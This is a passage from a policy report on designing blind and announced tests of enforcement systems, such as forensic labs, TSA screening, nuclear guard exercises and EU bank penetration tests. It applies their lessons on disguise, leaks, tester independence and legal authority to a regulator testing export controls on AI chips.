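2. The division then obtains or makes the evidence. It buys blood with a known alcohol content and removes the vendor's label. It uses drugs and guns that the police were about to destroy, and volunteers handle tools and drinks cans to leave fingerprints.
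3. Staff pack the evidence as the police would and take it to the police property room, where it gets an ordinary barcode.
4. The division requests an analysis in the name of a real police officer, because analysts can see who asked. Several officers have agreed to lend their names. The division tells the officer about each case, so that an analyst who phones with a question doesn't hear that the officer knows nothing about it.
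5. The case joins the queue, and an analyst works on it and reports a result. The quality division compares this with the answer it expected.

The test is blind but not always double-blind. Drug supervisors know which cases are tests so that they can avoid giving similar ones to analysts who sit next to each other. Managers in the fingerprint section usually know too, so that they can keep an examiner from repeatedly matching prints to the same invented person and getting suspicious. These precautions are sensible, but a supervisor who knows a case is a test can accidentally reveal it.

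Houston also gives analysts a $10 coffee-shop gift card for correctly identifying a test, and charges them $1 for wrongly calling a real case a test. Analysts have to give their reasons, which the division uses to improve the next batch of tests. Without the reward, an analyst who spotted a test might say nothing, and the laboratory would still think its disguise had worked.

The programme aims for mock cases to equal 5% of each section's completed casework. Supplies are cheap except for the blood, which cost about $29,000 in 2018. Labour is the bigger burden, and Hundl and colleagues think a laboratory needs at least two full-time staff to do the work.

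### How often the analysts noticed

Houston submitted 973 mock cases between September 2015 and the end of 2018, and analysts completed 901 of them. In 40 of those, all firearms cases, a second examiner who knew it was an exercise checked the first examiner's work without seeing the conclusions. Analysts recognised 51 of the other 861 cases as mock cases, or 5.9%.

| Section | Completed | Recognised | Share |
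|---|---|---|---|
| Blood and urine | 381 | 13 | 3.4% |
| Seized drugs | 284 | 31 | 10.9% |
| Comparing fingerprints | 107 | 1 | 0.9% |
| Finding fingerprints on objects | 34 | 3 | 8.8% |
| Firearms | 25 | 3 | 12.0% |
| DNA, digital, audio and video | 30 | 0 | 0% |

Drug cases were hard to fake at first because the quality division used pure samples from a vendor, which didn't look like the drugs sold on the streets of Houston. Examiners recognized some planted cases partly by luck. One firearms examiner correctly guessed that a case was planted because the gun "smelled familiar", although she had never examined it before.

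Hundl and colleagues report that analysts completed all 901 cases satisfactorily, but the mock cases still exposed faults. In one drug case, the supervisor and the analyst both overlooked a ticked box on the submission form requesting a fingerprint examination, and the drug analysis ruined the chance of finding prints. The laboratory now has a third person check for the tick. Defining success narrowly, such as by whether the analyst named the right drug, can therefore hide the failures that blind tests are best at finding.

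The testers made mistakes too. In one case, an analyst reported cocaine and methamphetamine where the division expected only cocaine, because the division had contaminated the sample. An overseer should check its own work before recording a surprising result as an error. For a chip regulator, this means confirming that the test chip was in the location specified in the scenario.

Houston's analysts know the programme exists, though not which cases belong to it. Peter Stout, now the laboratory's chief executive, said at the launch that blind tests "change people's behavior", and he meant it as a benefit. The change probably is a benefit, but it complicates the measurement. The results come from analysts who know any case might be a test. Those analysts may have been less careful before 2015, and might become less careful again if the programme ended.

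### Scoring an inconclusive answer

It isn't always obvious whether an answer is right. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis* (Moral, Hundel and colleagues, 2019) covers 317 of the Houston blood cases. The laboratory found no alcohol in any of the 89 alcohol-free samples. In the other 228, the average result at each of five concentrations was between 0.4% and 6.3% below the target, within the laboratory's stated uncertainty of about 9%. The lowest target was 0.08 grams per 100 millilitres, the legal limit for drivers in Texas, and every result for it fell between 0.073 and 0.078. These results count as correct because the margin of uncertainty includes the target, but someone who looked only at the reported number would conclude that the driver was under the limit.

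Firearms examinations are harder to score. Examiners compare marks on bullets and cartridge cases to decide whether the same gun fired them. They can answer "identification" (same gun), "elimination" (different guns) or "inconclusive". *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports 570 determinations from 51 mock cases between December 2015 and June 2021. No examiner matched items from different guns or ruled out a true match.

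However, the examiners called 225 comparisons inconclusive when a correct answer existed. Neuman and colleagues report this as 40.3% of 558 comparisons, a total that leaves out 12 whose true answer had been lost but includes 29 items, such as bullet fragments, that were never suitable for comparison. The share is 42.5% of the 529 comparisons that had a yes-or-no answer.

| True answer | Comparisons | Correct | Inconclusive | Wrong |
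|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same gun | 386 | 267 (69%) | 119 (31%) | 0 |
| Different guns | 143 | 37 (26%) | 106 (74%) | 0 |
| Total | 529 | 304 (57%) | 225 (43%) | 0 |

The examiners scored 100% if inconclusive answers count as acceptable and 57% if they count as failures. Excluding inconclusive answers also gives 100%, but on only 304 comparisons.

Houston counts inconclusive results as acceptable when the evidence is too poor to support a firmer answer. Neuman and colleagues argue that examiners forced to answer yes or no would make real errors, and they compare an inconclusive result to a chemical test that can't detect a substance below a certain concentration. This is partly reasonable, since a badly deformed bullet may carry too few marks for anyone to reach a conclusion, and Houston deliberately submitted difficult items. Examiners called 62% of bullet comparisons inconclusive, compared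 with 22% for cartridge cases, which pick up marks from more parts of a gun.

But an examiner could earn a perfect score under this rule by calling everything inconclusive. Whether an inconclusive answer was justified has to be settled before the examiner gives it, and Houston didn't consistently record which items its managers expected to be undecidable. The answers also aren't neutral. In these cases an inconclusive result was 74/31, or about 2.4, times as likely when the guns were different as when they were the same. A juror who takes "inconclusive" to mean "possibly a match" may be getting it backwards. (The 2.4 shouldn't be carried over to real casework, since the cases were unusually hard and a single case could supply dozens of comparisons.)

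A chip regulator will meet the same problem when an analyst neither pursues an alert nor dismisses it. Suppose the regulator stages 20 violations. Enforcement catches 8, analysts dismiss 5 as network faults, and 7 are still unresolved at the deadline. The detection rate is 40% if the unresolved alerts count as misses and 75% if they count as catches. The earlier scenario template treats them as misses, which seems right for chips that can be moved while the case is open. Reporting the unresolved cases separately is still useful, because an analyst who dismisses a true alert may need better training, while one who can't decide may need better data or more time.

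### Putting the signal into the sensor

How much of a system a planted case can test depends on where the case enters it. Physicists demonstrated this in 2010 at LIGO, a pair of American gravitational-wave detectors, and at Virgo, their European partner. Gravitational waves are ripples in space, produced for instance when two black holes merge. They very slightly change the distances between mirrors hung kilometres apart, and lasers measure the change. Nobody had yet observed a wave directly. The collaboration let a few members secretly fake a signal, and everyone else knew that they might.

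On 16 September 2010 this small team used the devices that control the mirrors to move the mirrors as a passing wave would. The analysis software flagged the signal within minutes, and astronomers turned telescopes towards its apparent source. The source appeared to lie in the direction of the constellation Canis Major, so members called the event the "Big Dog". They spent about six months on it, estimated that noise would produce such a signal less than once in 7,000 years, and wrote a paper announcing the discovery. At a meeting in California on 14 March 2011, the collaboration's leaders opened a sealed envelope, which revealed that the signal was fake.

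The analysts noticed an earlier secret injection, in September 2007, but couldn't rule out noise confidently enough to claim a detection. In Houston's terms, they gave an inconclusive answer to a case that had a true answer.

Pasting a fake signal into the recorded data would have been far easier, but it would have tested only the software and the scientists who interpreted its output. Moving the mirrors also tested the lasers, the calibration that converts light into distance, the recording equipment, and the timing between sites thousands of kilometres apart. A physical signal also leaves consistent traces in the many other channels that record a detector's condition. Someone who pastes in a record has to fake those traces too, or anyone who checks the other channels could notice that they are missing.

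The chip equivalent of a pasted record is a false alert typed into the regulator's queue. It tests whether an analyst acts on an alert, but it will arrive even if every landmark server is switched off. A test chip that is physically moved has to answer a challenge with its own key over a real network, and the verifier has to detect the mismatch and raise an alert. False alerts are still useful, partly because they are cheap and help locate faults. If analysts act on 80% of false alerts but enforcement catches only 40% of displaced test chips, about half of the displaced chips are failing to produce an alert that reaches the queue.

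Even LIGO's test couldn't show that a real gravitational wave would move the mirrors as theory predicted, because no wave passed through the detectors. Houston's tests have similar gaps. Its mock cartridge cases bypass the national ballistics database, so that a fake crime isn't linked to a real gun, and its mock DNA profiles stay out of the national DNA database. A report on a covert test should state where the planted case entered the system, since everything before that point remains untested.

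People who expect tests may also mistake a real event for one. When LIGO recorded its first real gravitational wave in September 2015, many members initially suspected another planted signal, and the leaders had to confirm that there hadn't been one. This suspicion did little harm because the collaboration analysed every candidate as if it were real. An enforcement agency needs the same rule, or an analyst who thinks an alert is probably a test may let a real smuggler go.

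### A checklist of giveaways

Most of the giveaways below come from Houston's experience. The last comes from a Dutch police trial in 2015 and 2016, in which firearms examiners recognised three of 21 mock cases. The chip examples are suggestions.

| Giveaway | How analysts noticed | What might look odd on a chip case | Precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperwork | Handwriting too neat; packaging unlike the police's | A declaration with no blanks or errors | Copy the style of recent real cases, including their usual mistakes |
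| Timing | Near-consecutive case numbers in one batch | Several alerts soon after a policy meeting | Draw the dates at random and spread them out |
| Repeated materials | Neighbouring analysts got the same drug sample; a gun came from the laboratory's own collection | The same few test chips keep appearing | Rotate the materials and retire them |
| Missing or revealing history | The custody record showed that the quality division had held the item | A chip with no earlier reports, or one registered to the regulator | Build up an ordinary record over months; hide the testers' entries |
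| Too clean | Bullets undamaged; fingerprints too clear or in places where nobody grips a crowbar | A perfectly steady signal delay, with no lost replies | Use real equipment under ordinary conditions |
| Unusual combination | Cartridge cases from more than one gun in a single request | A tiny buyer with a very large order | Compare the case with the range of real ones |

A history of ordinary use takes the longest to fake. Houston's staff make calls, send messages and search the web on new phones before submitting them as evidence. A test chip would likewise need to do normal work at a normal data centre for some time before it went missing, so a regulator that wants to run tests in the autumn may have to install the chips in the spring.

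Copying real mistakes can also reveal a problem before any analyst opens a case. To make their cases believable, Hundl and colleagues had to imitate so many packaging and labelling errors that they concluded such errors happen far too often.

### Measuring recognition

A regulator can adapt Houston's bet to estimate how often its disguise fails. With a $10 reward for a correct call and a $1 penalty for a wrong one, an analyst gains on average by calling a case a test whenever the chance of being right is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. If 5% of cases are tests, an analyst who guesses at random loses an average of 45 cents per guess, but even a modest clue makes a guess worthwhile. This discourages blind guessing while encouraging analysts to report weak suspicions, which are the most useful ones for improving the disguise.

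Analysts should be able to flag any case as a suspected test, and they should do so before they learn the answer. The flags on real cases show how much of the apparent recognition is guesswork. Suppose a regulator plants 40 violations among 2,000 real alerts, and analysts flag 6 of the planted ones (15%) and 20 of the real ones (1%). If they would also have flagged 1% of the planted cases by chance, they genuinely recognised a share r, where

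0.15 = r + (1 − r) × 0.01

so r is about 14%.

The next step is to work out how much recognition could have changed the result. Suppose enforcement caught 22 of the 40, including all 6 that analysts had flagged. The detection rate is 55%. If enforcement would have missed all 6 without the clue, the true rate is 16 out of 40, or 40%. The regulator can report a range of 40% to 55% for these 40 cases, before allowing for chance. It shouldn't drop the flagged cases and report 16 out of 34, or 47%, because the cases that are easiest to recognise may also be the easiest, or the hardest, to catch.

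Flags will miss analysts who recognise a test and keep quiet. To check for this, the regulator could ask experienced analysts who are not on watch to sort a shuffled pile of 20 planted files and 20 real ones. If they sort about 20 correctly, the planted files are hard to tell from real ones. If they sort 35 correctly, something is giving the planted files away, and the analysts can probably say what it is. The exercise is deliberately severe, because analysts looking for fakes will tend to spot more than a busy colleague would. It is best run on draft cases before the covert test starts, while there is still time to fix the paperwork.

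## Keeping the testers independent and the test secret

A convincing disguise is useless if the people running the test give it away, which they may do by warning a colleague or by standing where they always stand during a test. How likely they are to do this depends on who they are and whom a bad result would embarrass. Some of the best evidence comes from the TSA, because different groups of testers tried the same kinds of breach on its screeners between 2015 and 2018.

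### Repeating the airports' own tests

Before 2016, TSA staff at each airport tested their own screeners. They recruited role players, whom the screeners weren't supposed to recognise, to carry guns, knives or fake bombs through the checkpoint or put them in checked luggage. Officials at headquarters doubted the results because some airports had higher detection rates than others on the same tests. In 2015 they hired a contractor to repeat the tests at 40 airports. GAO reported in September 2016 that screeners did worse on the contractor's tests, and the TSA concluded that the airports' own figures had probably overstated performance.

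One likely reason is that the role players were hard to keep anonymous. Officials at seven of the ten airports GAO contacted had trouble finding suitable people. One airport relied on customs officers and on state and local government employees. A smaller airport used new hires, the National Guard and FBI staff because its screeners knew most of the local TSA personnel. In *How Not to Red Team*, Micah Zenko of the Council on Foreign Relations suggests several ways a test could leak. Screeners may know the tester or recognise a government employee by appearance. Testers who sympathise with the screeners may give themselves away unintentionally, and some may tip off their friends. He says tip-offs happen "far too frequently" in both government and private testing, but gives no figures.

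The 2015 comparison was a natural experiment, so the difference in detection rates could have had other causes. The contractor's tests came later than the airports' tests, and its staff may have been better at hiding things. The TSA classifies the detection rates, so the public knows the direction of the difference but not its size. The gap narrowed during another six months of contractor testing. The TSA attributed this to closer contact with the airports' security directors, but screeners may also have learned to expect the contractor.

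A third group of testers did far more damage to the TSA's reputation that year. Auditors from the Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General, which is independent of the TSA, reportedly got mock explosives or banned weapons past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. The figure was leaked to ABC News. *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015) attributed it to officials briefed on the results. In one test, the auditor set off a metal detector, and the screener who patted him down missed the fake bomb taped to his back.

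The inspector general, John Roth, told Congress that his auditors had no "specialized background or training", according to Zenko. John Pistole, who headed the TSA in 2013, had that year called the covert testers "super terrorists" who knew exactly how screening worked. If Roth was right, expertise explains little of the result. The leak didn't reveal how the auditors chose their airports and hiding places, so 67 out of 70, like GAO's insurance results, is not a national failure rate.

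### Two teams running the same scenarios

The TSA's Security Operations office redesigned its covert tests in 2016. It kept the local teams and added headquarters teams to check them. About 30 TSA staff from various airports served on six headquarters teams, which travelled to airports where their members didn't work.

1. Every six months, headquarters assigned a set of scenarios to the local teams, which ran each one a specified number of times.
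2. Every quarter, it picked three of those scenarios for the headquarters teams to run as well.
3. It calculated each group's detection rate for three routes: on the tester's body, in a carry-on bag and in checked luggage.
4. If the two rates differed by more than a set number of percentage points, it treated the local results as suspect.

The TSA keeps secret how large a gap it permits between local and headquarters test results. From fiscal year 2018 it also counted the gap in the performance reviews of airport and regional security directors. This gave directors a reason to keep local tests honest, but they could also close the gap by warning screeners that the headquarters team was coming. GAO doesn't report that any director did this, but directors did receive notice of the visits. A small gap is therefore reassuring only if the headquarters team's tests are secret.

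The gap can give a rough idea of how many tests leak. Suppose local teams measure a detection rate of 80% and headquarters teams measure 50%. (These numbers are invented, since the real ones are classified.) If screeners always catch a test they have been warned about, and the teams are otherwise alike, the share of local tests that leaked, q, satisfies

0.80 = q + (1 − q) × 0.50

so q is 60%.

GAO analysed about 12,000 tests from fiscal year 2017 and 3,600 from the first half of fiscal year 2018. In each of the three half-years, local teams reported higher detection rates at checkpoints than headquarters teams did, both for items on the body and for items in carry-on bags. These gaps exceeded the TSA's limit every time, although they had generally shrunk by early 2018. For checked luggage, the gap stayed within the limit.

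Screeners of checked bags don't usually see the passenger, so they can't usually recognise a tester. The agreement on checked luggage therefore fits the pattern one would expect if checkpoint screeners were recognising testers, though GAO doesn't draw this conclusion.

Part of the gap GAO found may come from differences in which airports were tested. GAO counted local tests at all airports, including small ones that the headquarters teams generally didn't visit. Suppose screeners catch 60% of items at large airports and 80% at small ones, whoever runs the test. If a quarter of local tests take place at small airports, the local rate is 65% and the headquarters rate is 60%, even without a leak. Security Operations avoided this problem by comparing only the roughly 120 airports that both groups tested. Its officials still acknowledged a difference, so airport size probably doesn't explain the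 whole gap.

GAO's auditors also saw how tests leaked. At one airport, the official in charge of local testing stood at the checkpoint while the tests ran, and staff there said this was routine. At another, a screener said colleagues often knew a test was on because the testers always used the same bag. Screeners passed all three local tests that GAO watched, but failed "numerous" of the 19 headquarters tests. Three tests are too few to prove much, especially with auditors looking on.

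The local teams also built their own test items. Headquarters sent kits containing materials such as imitation explosive, but about 80 teams had to buy the remaining parts and pack the bags themselves. Small differences in construction can make an item easier or harder to find. This alone would make results erratic, but it would make them too high only if teams tended to build easy items. The programme's manager agreed that the results needed better checking but cited a lack of resources. GAO replied that standard items and clearer guidance would not cost much.

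The inflated rates also misled people outside the agency. Every quarter the TSA reported its local detection rates to the White House's Office of Management and Budget as a measure of how well screeners performed. In October 2018 it told the office that it was reassessing the figures and expected to have new measures by fiscal year 2020.

### How the Inspection office kept its tests secret

The TSA's other testing unit, Inspection, once had a similar weakness because some of its testers kept going back to the same airports. Inspection rewrote its rules in 2016, and GAO found that the first two studies under the new rules produced sound results. These were the main precautions.

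- The team tells the airport's security director about the test only immediately before it starts.
- Testers go through different checkpoints at the same time. Once screeners at one checkpoint know about a test, nobody can reliably stop the news from spreading to the others.
- The team leaves after the first round, for the same reason.
- Testers may not return to an airport until a set period has passed.
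- Headquarters specialists build every test item and hide it in the same way each time, and each tester has a detailed story about the purpose of the trip.
- The office's exclusion rules, fixed before testing, throw out a result if the screener has been tested with the same item before.

These precautions limit how many tests a team can run on each visit. When GAO accompanied an Inspection team to one airport, the team ran two scenarios at each of two checkpoints, four tests in all, and then stopped testing there. The TSA still seems to have preferred Inspection's approach, because in July 2018 it began moving all its covert testing of screeners to that office.

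A chip regulator could copy most of the list. It could start several staged diversions close together and wait until all had finished before revealing that any was a test. But secrecy would be harder to maintain than it is for the TSA, because an airport test is over in minutes, while the displaced-chip scenario described earlier gives enforcement 60 days to open a case. If the chance of a leak were 2% a week, a nine-week test would leak about 17% of the time. The regulator should therefore tell very few people, and record who knows and when they learned.

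### Guards who had seen the attack plan

Nuclear sites test their guards with mock attacks, in which one team tries to reach a target and the guards try to stop it. Y-12, a US Department of Energy (DOE) site in Tennessee, makes and dismantles nuclear weapon components and stores enriched uranium. On 26 June 2003 its guards, who worked for Wackenhut, faced four mock attacks. Computer simulations had predicted that the guards would decisively lose two, but they won all four, which made the site's manager suspicious.

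The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) found that someone had let two of the guards watch simulations of all four attacks the day before the test. The two guards denied that this had influenced them or the instructions they gave to others. But when the inspectors watched the simulations, they saw that certain early events would reveal which attack was under way. After the first attack, word of the order of the remaining ones also spread among junior guards. The inspector general judged the results "tainted" and unreliable.

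The inspectors interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors, several of whom described leaks going back to the mid-1980s. They said managers had told guards which building and wall the attackers would choose, what the target was, and whether to expect a diversion. Before one exercise in late 2000 or early 2001, guards reportedly had such details three weeks in advance, including the exact number of attackers. Interviewees also said managers had swapped in their best guards and kept extra ones on standby, and that guards had tampered with the sensors that register simulated hits.

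No documents supported these accounts, and the two Wackenhut employees whom witnesses named denied leaking anything. They said training concentrated on the site's weakest points, which were also the obvious places for a mock attack, so a guard could easily mistake ordinary training for a tip-off. This is plausible for some of the claims, but it doesn't explain how guards would know the number of attackers. The inspector general found the witnesses' testimony "credible and compelling".

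Wackenhut had a conflict of interest because it helped plan the tests in which its own guards defended the site, and the DOE considered the company's performance when setting its fee. The inspector general recommended asking whether one contractor should do both jobs. Wackenhut's managers had already adopted a simpler precaution against extra guards. They took a "snapshot" of where everyone was at a given moment and started the exercise from those positions.

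The leak was discovered only because simulations had predicted fewer than four wins out of four. Without them, the result would have looked like good news. A chip regulator should likewise write down beforehand what detection rate it expects, based on technical trials and earlier tests, and look for a leak if enforcement does much better. A surprisingly good result doesn't prove that anyone cheated, because the prediction may be wrong.

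The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) describes another leak at Y-12, in August 2012, during an inspection that followed a real break-in. This time the leaked test covered the guards' knowledge and skills. According to a news account, *DOE Blamed for Compromised Security Test*, the government emailed the test to the site's main contractor, which forwarded it to a manager at the guard company. It eventually reached shift captains and their subordinates, who treated it as a "training aid". The employees said they hadn't noticed the heading, "Y-12 Protective Force Test Key". The inspector general doubted their innocence but couldn't disprove it. The email was encrypted, which protected the test from outsiders, but it didn't include an instruction to keep the test from the guards.

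### Mock attacks at power plants

The NRC warns each American nuclear power plant before a mock attack, partly for safety and partly so that the plant can provide two sets of guards, one for the exercise and one to keep protecting the reactor. The law requires an exercise at least every three years and requires the NRC to reduce conflicts of interest that could affect the result.

Under the current procedure, which the NRC described in February 2026, inspectors spend a week at the plant studying its defences and writing an attack scenario. They give the scenario to a team of mock attackers, who work out the details. The plant then receives the full plan so that it can prepare the exercise and object to anything it considers unrealistic. The attack takes place after a two-week gap, which will become three weeks in 2027. Some of the plant's staff therefore know the plan well in advance, and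 the guards stay unaware of it only if those staff keep it secret.

To guard against bias, the NRC writes the scenarios itself, supplies standard equipment for simulating gunfire, and uses attackers who are independent of the plant. Their independence is limited, however, because a trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, manages one of the two attacking teams, and the plant owners Entergy and NextEra manage the other. NRC inspectors and military advisers do supervise both teams.

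The guards won 30 of 33 exercises in 2025, according to the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, whose total includes a visit to a nuclear fuel plant. One result was marginal, and the guards' defence was ineffective in the other two. Guards failed far more often in an earlier version of the programme. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* reports that by 1998 mock attackers had succeeded at 27 of the 57 plants tested, even though the owners had strengthened their security beforehand. The group is a long-standing critic of the industry, and the tests also differed, because the NRC demanded stronger defences and redesigned the exercises after 2001.

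The NRC is now giving the plants more control over the exercises. In April 2026 its commissioners decided to let plants help write the scenarios during the current three-year cycle, which ends in 2028. After that, the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) limits the agency to observing one exercise that the plant runs itself. The Nuclear Energy Institute had asked the NRC in 2025 to stop leading exercises.

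There are reasonable arguments for the change. Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, argued that involving the plants would make the scenarios more realistic, saying, "They know their facilities better than we do". He added that the NRC would still choose the target (Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026)). The NRC will also stop labelling results "effective" or "ineffective", because it thinks the labels encourage both sides to care too much about winning. Its staff point out that pauses and simulations can distort an exercise, so a loss doesn't always reflect a real weakness.

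But the airport results suggest that plants will appear to perform better when they test themselves, whether or not their security improves. The NRC's staff acknowledge that none of the three protections applies when they only observe a plant's own exercise. The NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) lists uneven quality among the drawbacks of letting plants write the scenarios, along with a "perception" that oversight is less direct. The TSA's experience indicates that the problem could be more than perception. Without the labels, outsiders will also find it harder to notice a sudden improvement.

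The commissioners told staff to adjust oversight quickly if performance declines, and inspectors will continue to check security in other ways. Inspectors could also keep leading exercises at a few randomly chosen plants, as a comparison. The staff are due to give the commissioners a transition plan by June 2028, so there is still time to include this.

### What an announced test can show

Announced tests are safer than covert ones, because armed guards who don't expect a mock attack might shoot at the people staging it. They can also be much larger, since an organiser can involve a whole guard force, outside experts and referees without having to keep dozens of people quiet. An announced test can still be partly secret. Everyone at Y-12 could know the date of the exercise without spoiling it, as long as the guards didn't know the plan.

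Guards who lose after weeks of preparation would probably also lose to a real attacker, so the 27 failures by 1998 were strong evidence of weakness. But guards who win may have won because of the preparation. An announced test therefore gives an upper limit on normal performance, provided preparation doesn't make people worse. It is least informative about vigilance, because it can't show whether a guard would have noticed an attack on an ordinary night.

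For chips, this suggests testing some steps openly. Reading alerts depends on an analyst's attention, so the test of that step should be covert. Reaching a foreign data centre and finding the right chips depends more on staff, travel and permission, which an announced exercise can test with the host government's help. Suppose covert tests show that analysts pursue 50% of alerts, and announced exercises show that inspectors arrive in time at 70% of sites. If the steps are independent, enforcement completes both in at most about 35% of cases, and probably fewer because the inspectors knew they were being tested.

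### Choosing the tester

No kind of tester is best in every respect. The table compares four kinds by what they want, what they can access, and how well they can keep a test secret.

| Tester | Incentive | Access | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house staff | Look good when their colleagues pass | Excellent; can run thousands of tests cheaply | Poor; those on watch know them and their habits |
| Regulator or head office | Wants reliable results, but may share the blame for bad ones | Good; can order tests at many sites | Good if testers travel and local managers hear late |
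| Inspector general | Gains credit for finding faults, so may favour hard cases | Strong legal powers, but less technical knowledge and fewer tests | Good during the test; results may leak after briefings |
| Contractor | Wants to please whoever pays | Depends on what the client arranges | Good if its staff are strangers; poor if it also works for the side being tested |

The same organisation can fall into different rows for different tests. BIS is an outside regulator when it checks whether a data centre reports a missing chip, but it is testing itself when it checks whether its own analysts read the report. GAO or the Commerce Department's inspector general would be a better choice for the second test, perhaps with a contractor to supply the technical skills.

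A tester may need help from chip makers and the companies that run landmark servers to register a test chip and give it a believable history, but the test also examines those companies' own systems. Wackenhut's double role at Y-12 is a good argument against letting these companies plan the test. The regulator could ask one or two people at such a company for specific help without telling them the date, the location or the expected signal.

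BIS could reasonably run most of the tests itself and have an outside tester repeat a random sample of the scenarios. It should publish both detection rates, and rely on the outsider's if the two differ substantially. The outsider should not report to the office whose work it checks. The contractor that exposed the airports' inflated results in 2015 worked for TSA headquarters, and the airports had no say in whether to hire it again.

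## Getting legal authority and preventing harm

Staging a breach usually means doing something that would be illegal if it weren't a test. In the displaced-chip scenario, the regulator's staff take a chip out of the only country where it is licensed to be. Other scenarios involve lying on an application or posing as a customer. The testers therefore need legal authority to deceive officials and firms, and immunity from prosecution for doing so. The operator has to consent, either at the time or through a condition in its licence. Customers whose data is on the same machines need protection too.

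The people on watch can't know about the test. A planted violation has to be lawful but look unlawful, so anyone who catches the testers has good reason to treat them as criminals.

### The courthouse arrests in Iowa

In 2019 the Iowa Judicial Branch, which runs the state's courts, hired the cybersecurity firm Coalfire to test its buildings and computers. It didn't want local police to know in advance. Two Coalfire employees, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, carried a letter of authorisation signed by three court officials. The most detailed account of what followed is a court filing by DeMercurio and Wynn (2026), *Plaintiffs' Statement of Facts in Resistance to Motion for Summary Judgment*. It gives their side, but much of it rests on police video and sworn testimony.

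Shortly after midnight on 11 September, the pair set off the alarm at the Dallas County Courthouse and waited for the police. A sergeant phoned one of the officials who had signed the letter, and the official confirmed the test was genuine. At 12:54 a.m. a deputy told the testers they could go. Sheriff Chad Leonard arrived two minutes later, told them the building belonged to the county and not the courts, and had them arrested for burglary. They spent about 20 hours in jail. A magistrate raised each tester's bond from $5,000 to $50,000. She later said she would have considered releasing them without bond if she had known who hired them.

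Prosecutors reduced the charges to trespass that October and dropped them in January 2020. In January 2026 the county agreed to pay the two men $600,000. In *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard*, their lawyer blamed a "turf war" between the sheriff and the state's courts (Diaz, 2026).

The sheriff may have had a point about the courts' authority over the building. The Associated Press (2019) reported that a law firm hired by the courts found the contract ambiguous about whether testers could enter after hours. The firm thought the courts could probably manage security in their own rooms, but it was unclear whether this extended to the rest of a county courthouse. The settlement didn't resolve that question. Still, the sheriff's dispute was with the courts, and he could have pursued it without jailing the testers.

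The letter had worked at the courts' own headquarters. In *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026), the testers say that a state trooper found them there, checked their authorisation and let them continue. The letter probably worked there because nobody disputed the courts' authority over the building. A chip regulator should therefore get permission from everyone with authority over the place where a test happens, even if one agency seems to have enough power.

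The dispute also damaged later testing. The state's chief justice banned physical break-ins and after-hours entry, and ordered court administrators to consult sheriffs. New contracts had to state precisely what testers could and couldn't do, according to Raccoon Valley Radio. In March 2020 the Iowa Senate voted 45 to 1 to give counties control of their courthouses. The bill's manager called the test "stupid", "dangerous" and "irresponsible", and warned that someone could have been shot (Boshart 2020, *Iowa Senate acts on courthouse jurisdiction*).

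### Mock attacks on European banks

The European Union avoids much of this trouble by requiring the firm being tested to arrange the test. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act of 2022 requires important financial firms to undergo threat-led penetration tests, which are mock cyberattacks on their live systems that imitate the attackers they are likely to face. A firm must hold one at least every three years, though its supervisor can change the frequency. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), in force since July 2025, sets the detailed rules, including which firms must normally be tested.

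| Type of firm | Covered if |
|---|---|
| Banks | Officially classed as systemically important, or part of such a group |
| Payment companies | Over €150 billion in payments in each of the past two years |
| Electronic money companies | The same, or over €40 billion of electronic money outstanding |
| Central securities depositories and central counterparties, which record and guarantee trades | Always |
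| Electronic trading venues | Largest national market share in some type of instrument in each of the past two years, or over 5% of the EU market |
| Insurers | They pass several size tests, including premiums over €1.5 billion and provisions for claims over €10 billion |

The authority can exempt a listed firm if its importance or risk doesn't justify a test, and can add firms that aren't listed.

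1. The authority notifies the firm, which has three months to submit an initial plan and six to submit a list of the functions to be tested. The firm's board must approve the list.
2. An outside intelligence company studies who might attack the firm and how, which typically takes about four weeks. The firm then picks at least three scenarios, and no more than one may be based on a speculative future threat.
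3. The testers attack for at least 12 weeks and report progress at least weekly. If they get stuck, the firm can give them information or access so that the later stages still get tested.
4. The firm tells its defenders that the attack was a test. The testers have four weeks from the end of the attack to write their report, and the defenders have ten weeks to write theirs. Within the same ten weeks, the two sides replay the attack together.
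5. After the authority has confirmed that both reports are complete, the firm has eight weeks to submit a summary and a repair plan. The plan must give the root cause of each fault and name who will fix it.
6. The authority issues a certificate.

A control team of the firm's own staff manages the test. The Commission wants the team to be as small as possible, with members senior enough to reach the board. Apart from the control team, only the board, the testers, the intelligence company and the authority may know about the test, and they refer to it by a code name where they can. If a defender notices the attack, the control team hears about it and can keep the response from escalating. The team's leader can suspend the test if it threatens to damage data or disrupt services.

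The certificate is easy to misread. It must give the dates of the test, the functions covered, the length of the attack and the documents the authority examined. It doesn't have to say whether the defenders noticed anything, so a bank whose defenders missed the whole attack could still receive one. (EU law calls the certificate an "attestation", but it has nothing to do with the signed reports that chips produce.)

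The firm also has a lot of influence over its own test, which is a concern after what happened at the airports. It chooses the testers. With the authority's approval, most firms may use their own staff for two tests out of three, but the largest banks must always use outsiders. The authority also approves the attack plan and takes part in every phase, so a firm would struggle to hide a bad result from it.

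### Permission to test chip enforcement

The European arrangement wouldn't work for every test of chip enforcement, because the operator's managers may be among the people being tested. If the regulator wants to know whether a data centre reports a missing chip, it can't ask the data centre's board to approve the test date.

A licence condition solves this by getting consent in advance. The licence could allow the regulator to stage violations involving the licensed chips without notice, and require the holder to bind its resellers and data centres to the same term. The operator would know that tests were possible but not when they would happen. Similarly, under the European Act, when a financial firm buys computing services for its critical functions, the contract must oblige the supplier to "participate and fully cooperate" in the firm's tests.

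A licence condition binds only the operator, so tests that deceive officials need a separate law to authorise them. For American chips, Congress could let named officials and their contractors use false identities, invented companies and false documents in approved scenarios. BIS could also issue a sealed export licence for each test chip, so that taking it abroad is legal even though its visible licence forbids it. The control team would keep the sealed licence where analysts couldn't find it.

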